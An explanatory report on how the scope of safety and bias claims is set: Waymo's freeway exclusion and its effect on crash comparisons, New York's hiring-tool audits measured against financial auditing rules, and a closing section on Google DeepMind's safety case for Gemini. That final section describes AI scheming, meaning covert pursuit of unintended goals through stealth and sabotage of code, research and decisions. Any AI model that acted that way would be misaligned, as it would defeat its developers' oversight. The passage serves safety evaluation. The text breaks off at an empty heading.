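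The same document says that Waymo "may choose to change the operating parameters" of some or all of its cars at various times, giving certain hours, road features and weather as examples. The domain in use on a given day can therefore be smaller than the approved domain, which is the outer limit under the state permit. On a stormy evening, the permit might allow driving on every road in Los Angeles while Waymo keeps its cars off the freeways and away from streets that flood.

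Floods show how much the conditions in which Waymo may operate can differ from those in which its cars actually run. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road that it could not cross, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator to which manufacturers report safety defects. NHTSA confirmed to Waymo that the resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo tightened its weather limits as a stopgap. The statement in the August file still includes "all rain", which accurately describes what Waymo may do but would mislead anyone who wanted to know when the cars run.

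This flexibility has a safety benefit, because the company can react to a new hazard without waiting for official approval. But it also lets Waymo restore what it removed, as long as the cars stay within the approved domain. Waymo did this in June, when it returned to the freeways.

### Repeated incidents in closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The service eventually ran in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Roadworks caused problems for the service within six months. Waymo describes the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls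 On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn figures from a later recall report.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix, with cars passing signs for closed ramps | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Freeway pause from 19 May, then a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
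| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | California restriction on 11 November, then a national pause and another recall |

The Phoenix closures were planned, so better information about roadworks could have kept the cars away. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between the cones that marked off a lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, or may have given more weight to avoiding some other hazard. In the second case, a car could detect the cones and still drive between them.

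*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo told FOX Business it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software" and expected to resume freeway routes soon. Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June, according to the version of the recall report that NHTSA received on 2 July. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, rank them higher among hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closure. All the cars capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June.

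The incidents listed in the next recall report began fourteen weeks after the return. The June software may have made such incidents rarer, but it did not stop them.

### The November restriction

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use the state's roads, restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November. The order covered Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280. The patrol was running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the vehicles behind them.

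Reports give different dates for this. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the closure to 5 November and the traffic break to 6 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places both in the previous week, which would fit the three incidents of 9 November in the recall report. The difference matters because Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as Wilkins (2026) quotes from the recall report in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Even if the Burlingame incident came before the update, the recall report lists three cars that entered coned-off lanes afterwards.

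The order became public on 17 November, when Waymo also confirmed that it had stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Two days later it filed two recalls. One followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's hand signals until something blocked the officer from view. Waymo had already finished the software update for that recall on 6 November. The other covers closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on a remedy. Each recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo's interim remedy was still to keep its cars off freeways.

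The actual problem was closed lanes, but excluding all freeways gives Waymo's cars a boundary they can reliably detect, because freeways are on the map and stay there. Excluding only construction zones would preserve the freeway service, including many miles on which the cars drive well. However, a car cannot follow that rule if it fails to detect a construction zone, and Waymo will not know about every closure in advance.

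Some hazards can't be avoided by restricting where the cars drive. In November NHTSA also began examining whether a software update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. A school bus can appear on almost any street, so Waymo has to make the software work unless it suspends service during school hours.

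### How California controls the domain

California requires a manufacturer to name the operating domain when applying to the DMV for a permit. The DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk in that domain. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes this procedure. The commission separately licenses paid rides and reviews the company's passenger safety plan, but it leaves driving safety to the DMV.

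The California DMV revised its rules in 2026. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, applicants must now describe their safety case, including the standards and methods they used and how their evidence supports it. They do not have to submit all the evidence, which the department expects to be long and technical. The DMV also removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case because manufacturers must keep refining the document throughout the system's life.

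To widen the domain, a company must file an amended application and wait for approval. Waymo's approved area began with San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, gained parts of Los Angeles in January 2024 and San José in March 2025, and grew again on 21 November 2025. The commission cleared the last expansion for paid driverless service almost nine months later, on 14 August 2026. The approved domain is thus close to a locked domain in one direction, because Waymo can't expand it by itself but can shrink the domain in use as often as it likes.

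The state can also shrink the domain. Drafts of the new rules described targeted limits on, for instance, location, speed or fleet size as an alternative to suspending a permit. In October 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Waymo's domain, by contrast, lost only freeways. A 2024 state law gives emergency officials a more limited power to send an electronic message requiring a company to direct its cars out of an area.

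The DMV decides when to act using monthly or quarterly data and a new power to demand information about particular incidents. It no longer requires companies to report every time a test driver switches off the automated system, even as a precaution. They now report only takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation serious enough to stop the system driving reliably. The department says the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and a cautious driver could indeed make a good system look bad. But under the new rule, a company might not have to report a test driver steering away from a row of cones as a precaution.

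### Conditions for returning

The restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrective action has worked. According to Potter, the company must prove that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The DMV has given no timetable, and the published conditions do not define "reliably".

A useful pass mark would count lane closures as well as miles, because a car could cover thousands of freeway miles at midday without meeting any roadworks. Suppose the DMV wanted 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with a closure ends with a car in a closed lane. Waymo would then need about 3,000 encounters without a failure, including the kinds of night-time closures and odd cone layouts that caused the problems. It could collect them without putting driverless cars back among road workers,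 since it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The specialists would have to wait until the software had chosen a path before they intervened, or Waymo would have to simulate what the car would have done.

Waymo replied that it was working with the DMV "diligently and responsibly to resume freeway operations". It stressed that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It told Paoletto that it had restricted freeway driving in other markets to "evaluate our performance".

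There were 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. Whether they were isolated depends on how many closures the cars handled correctly. If they handled 10,000 correctly, roughly 1 in 900 went wrong, and if they handled 1,000, about 1 in 90 did. Neither Waymo's reply nor the DMV's public explanation gives the number. The DMV's case rests more on the same type of failure recurring after Waymo said it had dealt with it.

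This exclusion is well run compared with the earlier cases. It removes a known danger to road workers, and Waymo can enforce it by changing the routes of cars it owns. In California the permit also forbids driverless freeway trips, so Waymo can no longer restore them on its own, as it did in June. Elsewhere the limit still depends on Waymo's decision and on the unfinished federal recall. The public knows which condition the company dropped and why, and can read about the failures in recall reports.

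The public knows less about the domain Waymo actually uses. Under the statement filed in California, Waymo may exclude certain roads, hours and weather, but the statement does not list what the company has excluded. A Phoenix resident cannot tell from it whether the cars avoid a particular junction today or will return to it next week. Outsiders also lack the freeway mileage behind the 11 incidents and the results that led Waymo to return to freeways in June. Those results would show whether Waymo had tested the new software against enough closures or was unlucky afterwards.

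### Removing freeway miles from a crash rate

Leaving out freeways also changes both the fleet's crash rate and the human rate it should be compared with. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles, 4 million on freeways and 6 million on city streets. It has two injury crashes on freeways and six on streets, or 0.8 per million miles overall. Human drivers in the same cities have 1 injury crash per million miles on freeways and 4 on streets, where there are more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians.

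People driving the same mix of roads would have 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4, or 2.8, crashes per million miles, so the fleet's crash rate is 71 percent lower than theirs. If the company then stops using freeways, the fleet's rate rises from 0.8 to 1.0, although the cars drive as before. The human rate on the remaining roads is 4, so the fleet's rate is now 75 percent lower.

| Fleet's roads | Fleet's crashes per million miles | Human rate on the same roads | Correct comparison | Comparison with the wrong human rate |
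|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways and streets | 0.8 | 2.8 | 71% fewer | 80% fewer, using streets only |
| Streets only | 1.0 | 4.0 | 75% fewer | 64% fewer, using both |

Comparing the fleet with the wrong human crash rate can make it look safer or less safe than it is. Even with the correct rate, dropping freeways increases the fleet's advantage from 71 to 75 percent fewer crashes than humans without any improvement in the driving, because the fleet had half the human crash rate on freeways and a quarter of it on streets.

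When robotaxis stop using the freeway, their passengers have to make the same trips on city streets. If a trip is 10 miles by freeway or 8 by city streets, a million such trips at these rates would lead to 10 injury crashes with human drivers on the freeway, 5 with robotaxis on the freeway and 8 with robotaxis on the streets. After the change, the company can correctly advertise 75 percent fewer crashes on the streets it uses, but a passenger is only 20 percent safer than with a human driver who takes the freeway, and less safe than when the robotaxi took the freeway.

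This is the best argument against a freeway ban. If ordinary crashes were the only danger, banning the robotaxis in this example from freeways would cause more injuries. The case for the real ban depends on a danger that had not yet shown up in the crash figures. Waymo reported no collisions from the 11 closed-lane incidents, so they don't raise its crash rate. But a car travelling at speed through a work crew could kill several people, and the DMV had repeatedly seen situations where that could have happened.

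### Waymo's published comparisons

Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries. Potter reports that these figures cover "rider-only" miles, those without a human driver, but does not give the human crash rates used for comparison. The figures could well be right, but a regulator would still learn little from them about freeways, because Waymo had driven the public on city streets for years before taking them on freeways.

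In its earlier research, Waymo was careful to compare its cars with human drivers on similar roads. In 2024, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo calculated human crash rates from police reports and mileage in the cities where the company operates, leaving out freeways because its driverless service did not yet use them. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues used such rates to assess 56.7 million rider-only miles, adjusting for the parts of each city where the cars drove most. Without that adjustment, a fleet concentrated in a busy city centre would be compared with an unfairly low human crash rate drawn partly from quiet suburbs.

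Freeway service makes it harder to match the human rate to Waymo's miles. If Waymo added its freeway miles to the total but kept the human rate for city streets, it would repeat the error that turned 71 percent into 80 percent in the invented example. It could avoid this by reporting freeways and streets separately. Separate figures would also stay valid when the company starts or stops freeway service, whereas a combined figure changes whenever the mix of roads does.

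The statistical correction for choosing a domain after seeing the results matters less here. Waymo left the freeways because its cars entered closed lanes, not because it had looked for the roads with the worst crash rates, so the choice had little effect on its crash rate on city streets.

Weather affects the comparison more subtly, because Waymo can withdraw its cars from a storm in which people keep driving. If storms account for 2 percent of human miles and 5 percent of human crashes, the human crash rate in all other weather is 3 percent lower than the overall rate. Using this lower rate in the city-street example would reduce the fleet's advantage only from 75 to 74 percent. Such weather limits could not explain a difference as large as the one Waymo reports, but they could matter for a company that claims to be slightly safer than people.

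### Tesla's difficult intersections

Tesla announced much finer restrictions for its robotaxis. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told CNBC in May 2025, a month before the service opened in Austin, that Tesla would confine the cars to the parts of the city it considered safest. They would drive around any intersection unless the company was highly confident that they would handle it well. Reuters reported just before the launch that the cars would also avoid bad weather. The first passengers rode by invitation, with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat.

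It was sensible for Tesla to start its service on easier routes, and Musk disclosed the policy before the launch. But he did not identify the intersections the cars would avoid or say how they had performed there. Texas did not then require a state permit for driverless service, so there was no filing like Waymo's in California to check the routes against.

Waymo's statement similarly allows restrictions "around certain road features". Outsiders would find these harder to check than a freeway restriction. Anyone can see whether a Waymo car takes the freeway, and crash statistics for freeways exist, but a passenger in Austin would struggle to tell whether a detour avoided an intersection the car could not handle or just traffic.

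Avoiding intersections can also distort a crash comparison far more than avoiding storms does. Suppose the difficult intersections account for 10 percent of human miles in a city but 40 percent of human crashes. If people have 4 crashes per million miles citywide, their rate on the remaining streets is 4 × 0.6 / 0.9, or about 2.7. A robotaxi with 2.7 crashes per million miles on those streets would seem a third safer than a human driver against the citywide rate, but it would be no safer than people driving the same routes. To correct the comparison, a researcher would need the list of avoided intersections.

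## New York's hiring-tool audits and the rule financial auditors follow

Job applicants can't see how an employer's software screened them, so New York City requires employers to publish yearly audits of such software for bias by race and sex. But the employer largely decides whether the law applies to its software and can influence which applicants the audit counts. Financial auditors also face pressure from their clients to change the terms of an audit, but their standards forbid them to do so without a good reason.

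### What the law requires

The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. It applies only when an employer uses the software "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", according to the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which includes the city's later rules.

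An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Before using it, the employer must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

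The main measure in the audit is the impact ratio. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 100 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50 percent for men and 40 percent for women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, or 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

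If the software gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls this unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. A tool could place equal shares of men and women above the median and still fill the top tenth mostly with men. An employer that interviewed only that tenth would interview mostly men but publish a perfect ratio of 1.

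Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under the federal "four-fifths" rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, but an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies with the law as long as it publishes the figure. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure could help someone sue under them. Illinois, by contrast, prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions in January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

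### How employers decide whether a tool is covered

Under the city's rules, software substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40 percent, an interview 35 percent and references 25 percent. If the employer changes the weights to 33, 34 and 33 percent, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same and rejects many of the same people.

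No official checks the weights in advance, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge the employer's decision. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that software suppliers had lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups had asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because they expected employers to use it to avoid the law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits in late 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. That may well be true of many of them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website has no hiring software, has decided that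 its software is not covered, or is breaking the law.

One employer in the survey said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black, 2023) reports that other companies discussed doing the same. Excluding New York jobs narrows the tool's operating domain, and the employer can enforce that limit by sending New York applications to human recruiters. The employer still uses the software on applicants in other cities, and nobody has had to audit it.

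### Choosing the applicants to count

Once an employer accepts that the law applies, someone has to choose the data for the audit. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners. One auditor said that the city's guidance hardly mentions how to sample a client's records, and that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing this, and the remark isn't evidence of how often anyone does.

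The law allows some omissions, and Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that an audit can leave out certain periods if it discloses the choice. An auditor may also omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because a handful of applicants can produce an extreme figure by chance. The summary must still give the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in the group and their selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio. This is fuller disclosure than for most of the omissions in earlier sections, though the groups affected are mainly Indigenous people, about whom the audits already provide the least information.

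The auditor also has discretion in choosing the comparison group. In the earlier draft of *Auditing Work* (2024), the same auditor objects that the law compares everyone with whichever group did best, whereas traditional analyses name the protected group before anyone looks at the data. The auditor thought the law's approach undermined the statistics and allowed cherry-picking. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54 percent of audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the comparison group has the highest rate. Most of these seem to come from different readings of the rule, but using a comparison group with a lower rate raises every ratio in the table.

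Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. For 62 percent of the audits, they could not identify which jobs the employer used the tool for. The law lets auditors combine data from different jobs, and even from different employers, so applicants may not know whether an audit includes the job they are applying for. A few audits used invented data, and at least one used scores from a random-number generator instead of the software's.

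### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the audit leaves them out of its calculations. It must report how many applicants it left out, and 83 percent of the audits in the collection reported leaving some out.

In the worked example in New York City's rules, the software advances 412 of 797 White applicants (52 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 percent), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. This calculation leaves out another 250 applicants whose race or sex is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far these applicants could move the ratio by assuming that they all belong to one group. If all 250 were Black and the software rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 / 640, or 27 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If the software advanced them all, the ratio would rise to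 1.27.

Neither extreme is likely. If the unknown applicants had the same racial mix as the others, about 38 would be Black. Rejecting all 38 would still lower the ratio to 0.77, below the four-fifths mark.

Across the audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70 percent of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28 percent under the milder one. These figures are limits on the possible effect of the missing data, not estimates of how many ratios are actually too low. Applicants may leave the question blank for reasons unrelated to the employer. But an employer that wanted a better ratio could benefit from poor record-keeping, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish the two cases.

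### What employers did after seeing results

The interviews contain some evidence that employers withhold audits. Wright and colleagues, who worked alongside the interview study, report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. The published interview study does not describe any such case. Neither paper gives the number of clients who did this or the audit results.

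Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that removed its audit from its website. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer did not reply to their questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the software in New York.

Employers have a motive to hide bad results, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the $547,500 penalty for a year of daily violations at the maximum rate. The published figures also looked suspiciously good at first. Wright and colleagues found that only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors had told the interviewers that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below that level. In the larger collection, however, 53 percent of audits include at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be correct because each audit reports many ratios, but the second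 is hard to reconcile with employers hiding every bad result.

In April 2023, the city's final rules clarified when a tool counts as the main factor in a decision. Several clients of Paul White, an auditor interviewed by Fleischer-Black, then set their audits aside, saying that people played a large enough part in their decisions. Some may have known their results by then, but the reported reason is the new definition. Another auditor told Groves and colleagues that some clients were "frugal" with their data at first and gave full access after early results indicated a problem. These clients changed the data after a result, but they did so by adding records. More data can correct a misleading small sample, but it also gives a client another chance at a better number.

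None of these studies documents an employer that removed jobs, applicants or dates from an audit because it had seen a bad ratio. They show that some employers kept finished audits private and that the law allows a late change of scope. How often employers make such changes is unknown. Employers need not disclose in a published audit when they chose the data, and Gerchick and colleagues found that they often overwrote old reports by posting new ones at the same web address.

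### Weak enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also found that 75 percent of their test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the department.

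The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of the tools. These could help inspectors decide whether a tool is covered, which they can't learn from an audit report. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. But neither better complaint handling nor a study would reveal that an employer had dropped a group of jobs from its audit, which the auditor is best placed to know.

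### The financial auditors' rule

Financial auditors have long had clients who want to change an audit once it starts going badly. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes standards that auditors use in well over 100 countries. Its International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 210 governs the agreement between auditor and client, and paragraph 14 forbids the auditor to accept a change in the terms without "reasonable justification".

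Paragraph 15 applies the same test when a client asks, before the audit is finished, to replace it with a service that gives readers less assurance. An example is a review, in which the accountant mainly asks questions and compares figures. If the auditor agrees to a change, paragraph 16 requires both sides to record the new terms in writing. If the auditor refuses and the client won't let the original audit continue, paragraph 17 requires the auditor to withdraw where the law allows. The auditor must also work out whether it has a duty to tell anyone else, such as the company's board, owners or regulator.

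Under the guidance attached to the standard, a client may have a good reason to request a change if its circumstances are different and it no longer needs the same service, or if it misunderstood what it was buying. A change may be unreasonable if it appears to relate to information that is incorrect, incomplete or otherwise unsatisfactory. In the guidance's example, an auditor can't find enough evidence for the money that customers supposedly owe a company, so the company asks for a review instead of an audit to avoid a published reservation about its accounts.

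This rule allows changes after the auditor has seen some results, but the auditor must examine the client's reason. A request made the day after a bad result needs more examination than one made before the work began.

A bias audit is closer to the work covered by another of the board's standards, ISAE 3000, which applies to assurance on subjects other than past financial information, such as a company's emissions. ISAE 3000 contains the same ban on unjustified changes and adds that, even after a justified change, the auditor must not disregard evidence obtained before it. Nor may an auditor who can't find enough evidence for a strong conclusion use that as a reason to switch to an engagement that requires less evidence.

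ISA 705 covers clients who don't change the terms of the audit but block part of the work. The auditor must ask management to remove the restriction and, if it refuses, tell the people who oversee management and look for another way to get the evidence. If the missing evidence could matter but affects only a limited part of the accounts, the auditor gives a "qualified" opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If the possible effects are so widespread that an exception would not convey how serious they are, the auditor must withdraw from the audit or, where that isn't possible, state that it can't give an opinion.

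One part of the financial model would be a poor choice for hiring tools. Under the guidance to ISA 210, when an auditor has good reason to change an audit to a review, the new report should generally not mention the original audit, to avoid confusing readers. Readers of the accounts have to trust the auditor's judgement that the change was justified. Job applicants would have less reason for such trust, and they would want to know if an audit had originally covered more jobs.

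### A client that wants to drop its warehouse jobs

A hypothetical retailer uses the same software to screen applicants for office and warehouse jobs. It hires an auditor to test the software for each use and report the results separately.

| Jobs | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 0.95 |
| Warehouse | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.71 |
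| Both together | 820 of 2,000 (41%) | 530 of 1,500 (35%) | 0.86 |

The auditor shows the retailer a draft, and the retailer asks to leave out the warehouse jobs. The retailer can't plausibly blame a small sample, because a gap this large among 1,500 applicants would almost never arise by chance. The Hartford, an insurer, had a better case for caution in a real audit described by Fleischer-Black, because it had about 140 applications for each of two jobs. It published the required ratios even though its audit included a warning that they "may be volatile or meaningless".

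If the retailer's only reason is that 0.71 looks bad, the auditor should refuse. As in the guidance's example, the client wants different terms to avoid an unfavourable report, although the company in that example lacked evidence, while the retailer has good evidence of an unwelcome result.

Suppose instead the retailer says it stopped using the software for warehouse jobs two months before the draft. That would be a change in circumstances, and dated records could confirm it. The auditor could then agree to report on the office jobs alone, but under ISAE 3000 it could not disregard the 0.71 and would need to ask why women did worse. If the software marks down applicants for gaps in their work history, it may be doing the same to women who apply for office jobs, and the 0.95 might not reveal this if those women were better qualified in other ways.

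The retailer might also say that it included the warehouse records by mistake, because a staffing agency screens those applicants with its own settings. This could be true. Groves and colleagues' interviewee recalled clients who reacted to bad results by saying they must have supplied the wrong data, and some presumably had. The auditor should check the agency's contract and the software's logs. It should also check the office data for similar mistakes, since a ratio of 0.95 gave the retailer no reason to look for errors there.

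The hardest request comes from a retailer that sees the 0.71, stops using the software for warehouse jobs the same day, and asks for an audit of only the remaining jobs. Narrowing the operating domain this way is responsible, and the auditor has no reason to object to it. But the audit describes how the software treated people who have already applied. The auditor can finish the original report, including the failing 0.71, and add the date the retailer stopped using the software for warehouse jobs. Next year's audit can then cover only office jobs.

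If the retailer had instead withheld the warehouse data before anyone calculated a ratio, ISA 705 would be the closer model. The auditor would ask for the data, go to the board if management refused, and perhaps try to get the records from the software's supplier. If that failed, the auditor could report that it had tested the office jobs but had been unable to test the warehouse jobs.

An auditor's withdrawal may not protect anyone, because the retailer could hire a second auditor, supply only the office data and publish a ratio of 0.95. New York's law would not require it to mention the first audit. By contrast, if a company listed on an American stock exchange dismisses its financial auditor, or the auditor resigns, the company must announce this and disclose any recent disagreements, including those about the scope of the audit. The former auditor must also write a letter stating whether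 it agrees with the company's account.

### Who picks the first scope

The retailer could have hidden the warehouse result more easily by asking for a single figure for all its jobs from the start. The audit would then have reported 0.86, as the last row of the table shows. The law allows this, and the financial auditors' rule would not apply because the terms would never have changed.

This matters less in a financial audit because accounting rules determine what the accounts must contain. A company can't normally leave out a loss-making subsidiary before the audit begins. Employers have no equivalent list of the jobs, locations and dates that a bias audit must cover, so a rule that protects the original scope can protect a scope the employer chose to suit itself.

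The employer may know its results before it chooses the audit's scope. Some firms in the interview study help clients become "audit ready", for instance by improving their data, but don't perform audits themselves. A retailer that discovered the 0.71 during such work could then hire an auditor for its office jobs alone. Groves and colleagues report no client that did this, and preparation is useful, since several auditors complained about poor data. Registering the audit plan in advance would show when the employer set the scope, but not whether it had already tested the tool privately.

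ISAE 3000 offers a partial safeguard against this. Before accepting the work, the auditor must judge whether it has a "rational purpose", and the guidance suggests considering which parts the client wants to exclude and why. An auditor who took this seriously would ask the retailer why an audit of its hiring software omitted the warehouse. The retailer would have to answer, though it could answer falsely.

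### Who pays the auditor

Financial auditors also depend on fees from the companies they audit, so their rule has not always been enough. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit and puts a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor.

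New York's rules are looser than the one for financial auditors. The auditor cannot be someone who helped develop or distribute the tool, and cannot work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier during the audit. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor. Many of the auditors in the interview study worked for clients they already knew, and some also sold them advice. A few employers had another of their own departments do the audit, reasoning that it counted as independent. The city's ban on employment relationships appears to rule this out.

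An experiment with pollution audits suggests that these arrangements matter. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors chosen and paid by the factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid. But the original misreporting is a clear warning for hiring audits, where reporting a result just above 0.8 is equally tempting.

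### Whether AI auditors have to follow the rule

Most of New York's bias auditors don't appear to be bound by any professional standard of this kind. The city requires them to be independent and impartial but does not license them or tell them how to respond if a client changes the scope. One firm in the interview study said that it followed ISAE 3000 voluntarily. A firm that publicly claims to comply with that standard must follow its rules on changed terms and its demanding requirements on ethics and quality control. Accountancy firms doing this work as a formal assurance engagement would normally have to follow it or a national equivalent. Their professional bodies can discipline them if they don't, but a software consultancy that drops the warehouse jobs does not risk losing a professional licence.

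Several researchers want algorithm audits to work more like financial audits. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam and colleagues, some of them from a firm that conducts many of New York's audits, propose a "criterion audit", in which the auditor tests a company's claims against criteria set in advance and reaches an overall conclusion, as a financial auditor does. Groves and colleagues suggest a supervisory body like the one that oversees auditors of listed American companies. Gerchick and colleagues want a public agency to keep every audit so that employers can't quietly replace old ones.

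Without an agreed standard for passing, an auditor's conclusion that a tool passed could mislead applicants more than a plain table of ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that said tools had "passed" even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown. They found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Standards for AI auditors are beginning to appear. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify how companies manage their AI systems. The certificate covers a company's procedures, so an applicant could not learn from it whether a bias audit had left out the warehouse.

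New York could act without waiting for a whole profession to develop, because the city's rules already define an independent auditor and list what a published summary must contain. The city could also require auditors to refuse unjustified changes of scope, and require the summary to list every group of jobs in the original agreement, with the date and reason for any removal. In the invented case, the retailer could still stop using the software in its warehouse, but applicants would see that the audit had once included those jobs.

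## Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming

The retailer could not have dropped its warehouse jobs without changing a list that the auditor could check. The limits of a frontier AI safety case are harder to find because developers spread them over a main claim, a description of the setting and a set of assumptions. In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but outside reviewers reported in April 2026 that they could not tell exactly what it covered.

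### The argument

An AI system is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In their safety case, set out in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini lacks the ability to cause severe harm even if its goals are bad. They did not try to prove that its goals are right, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

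Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), who carried out the outside review, describe the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The first premise is that a model with bad goals would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, Gemini cannot cause severe harm.

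Phuong and colleagues base the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. They reason that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need the same skill. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the three kinds of harm Phuong and colleagues had in mind: sabotage of code, research and decisions.

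### The tests and their results

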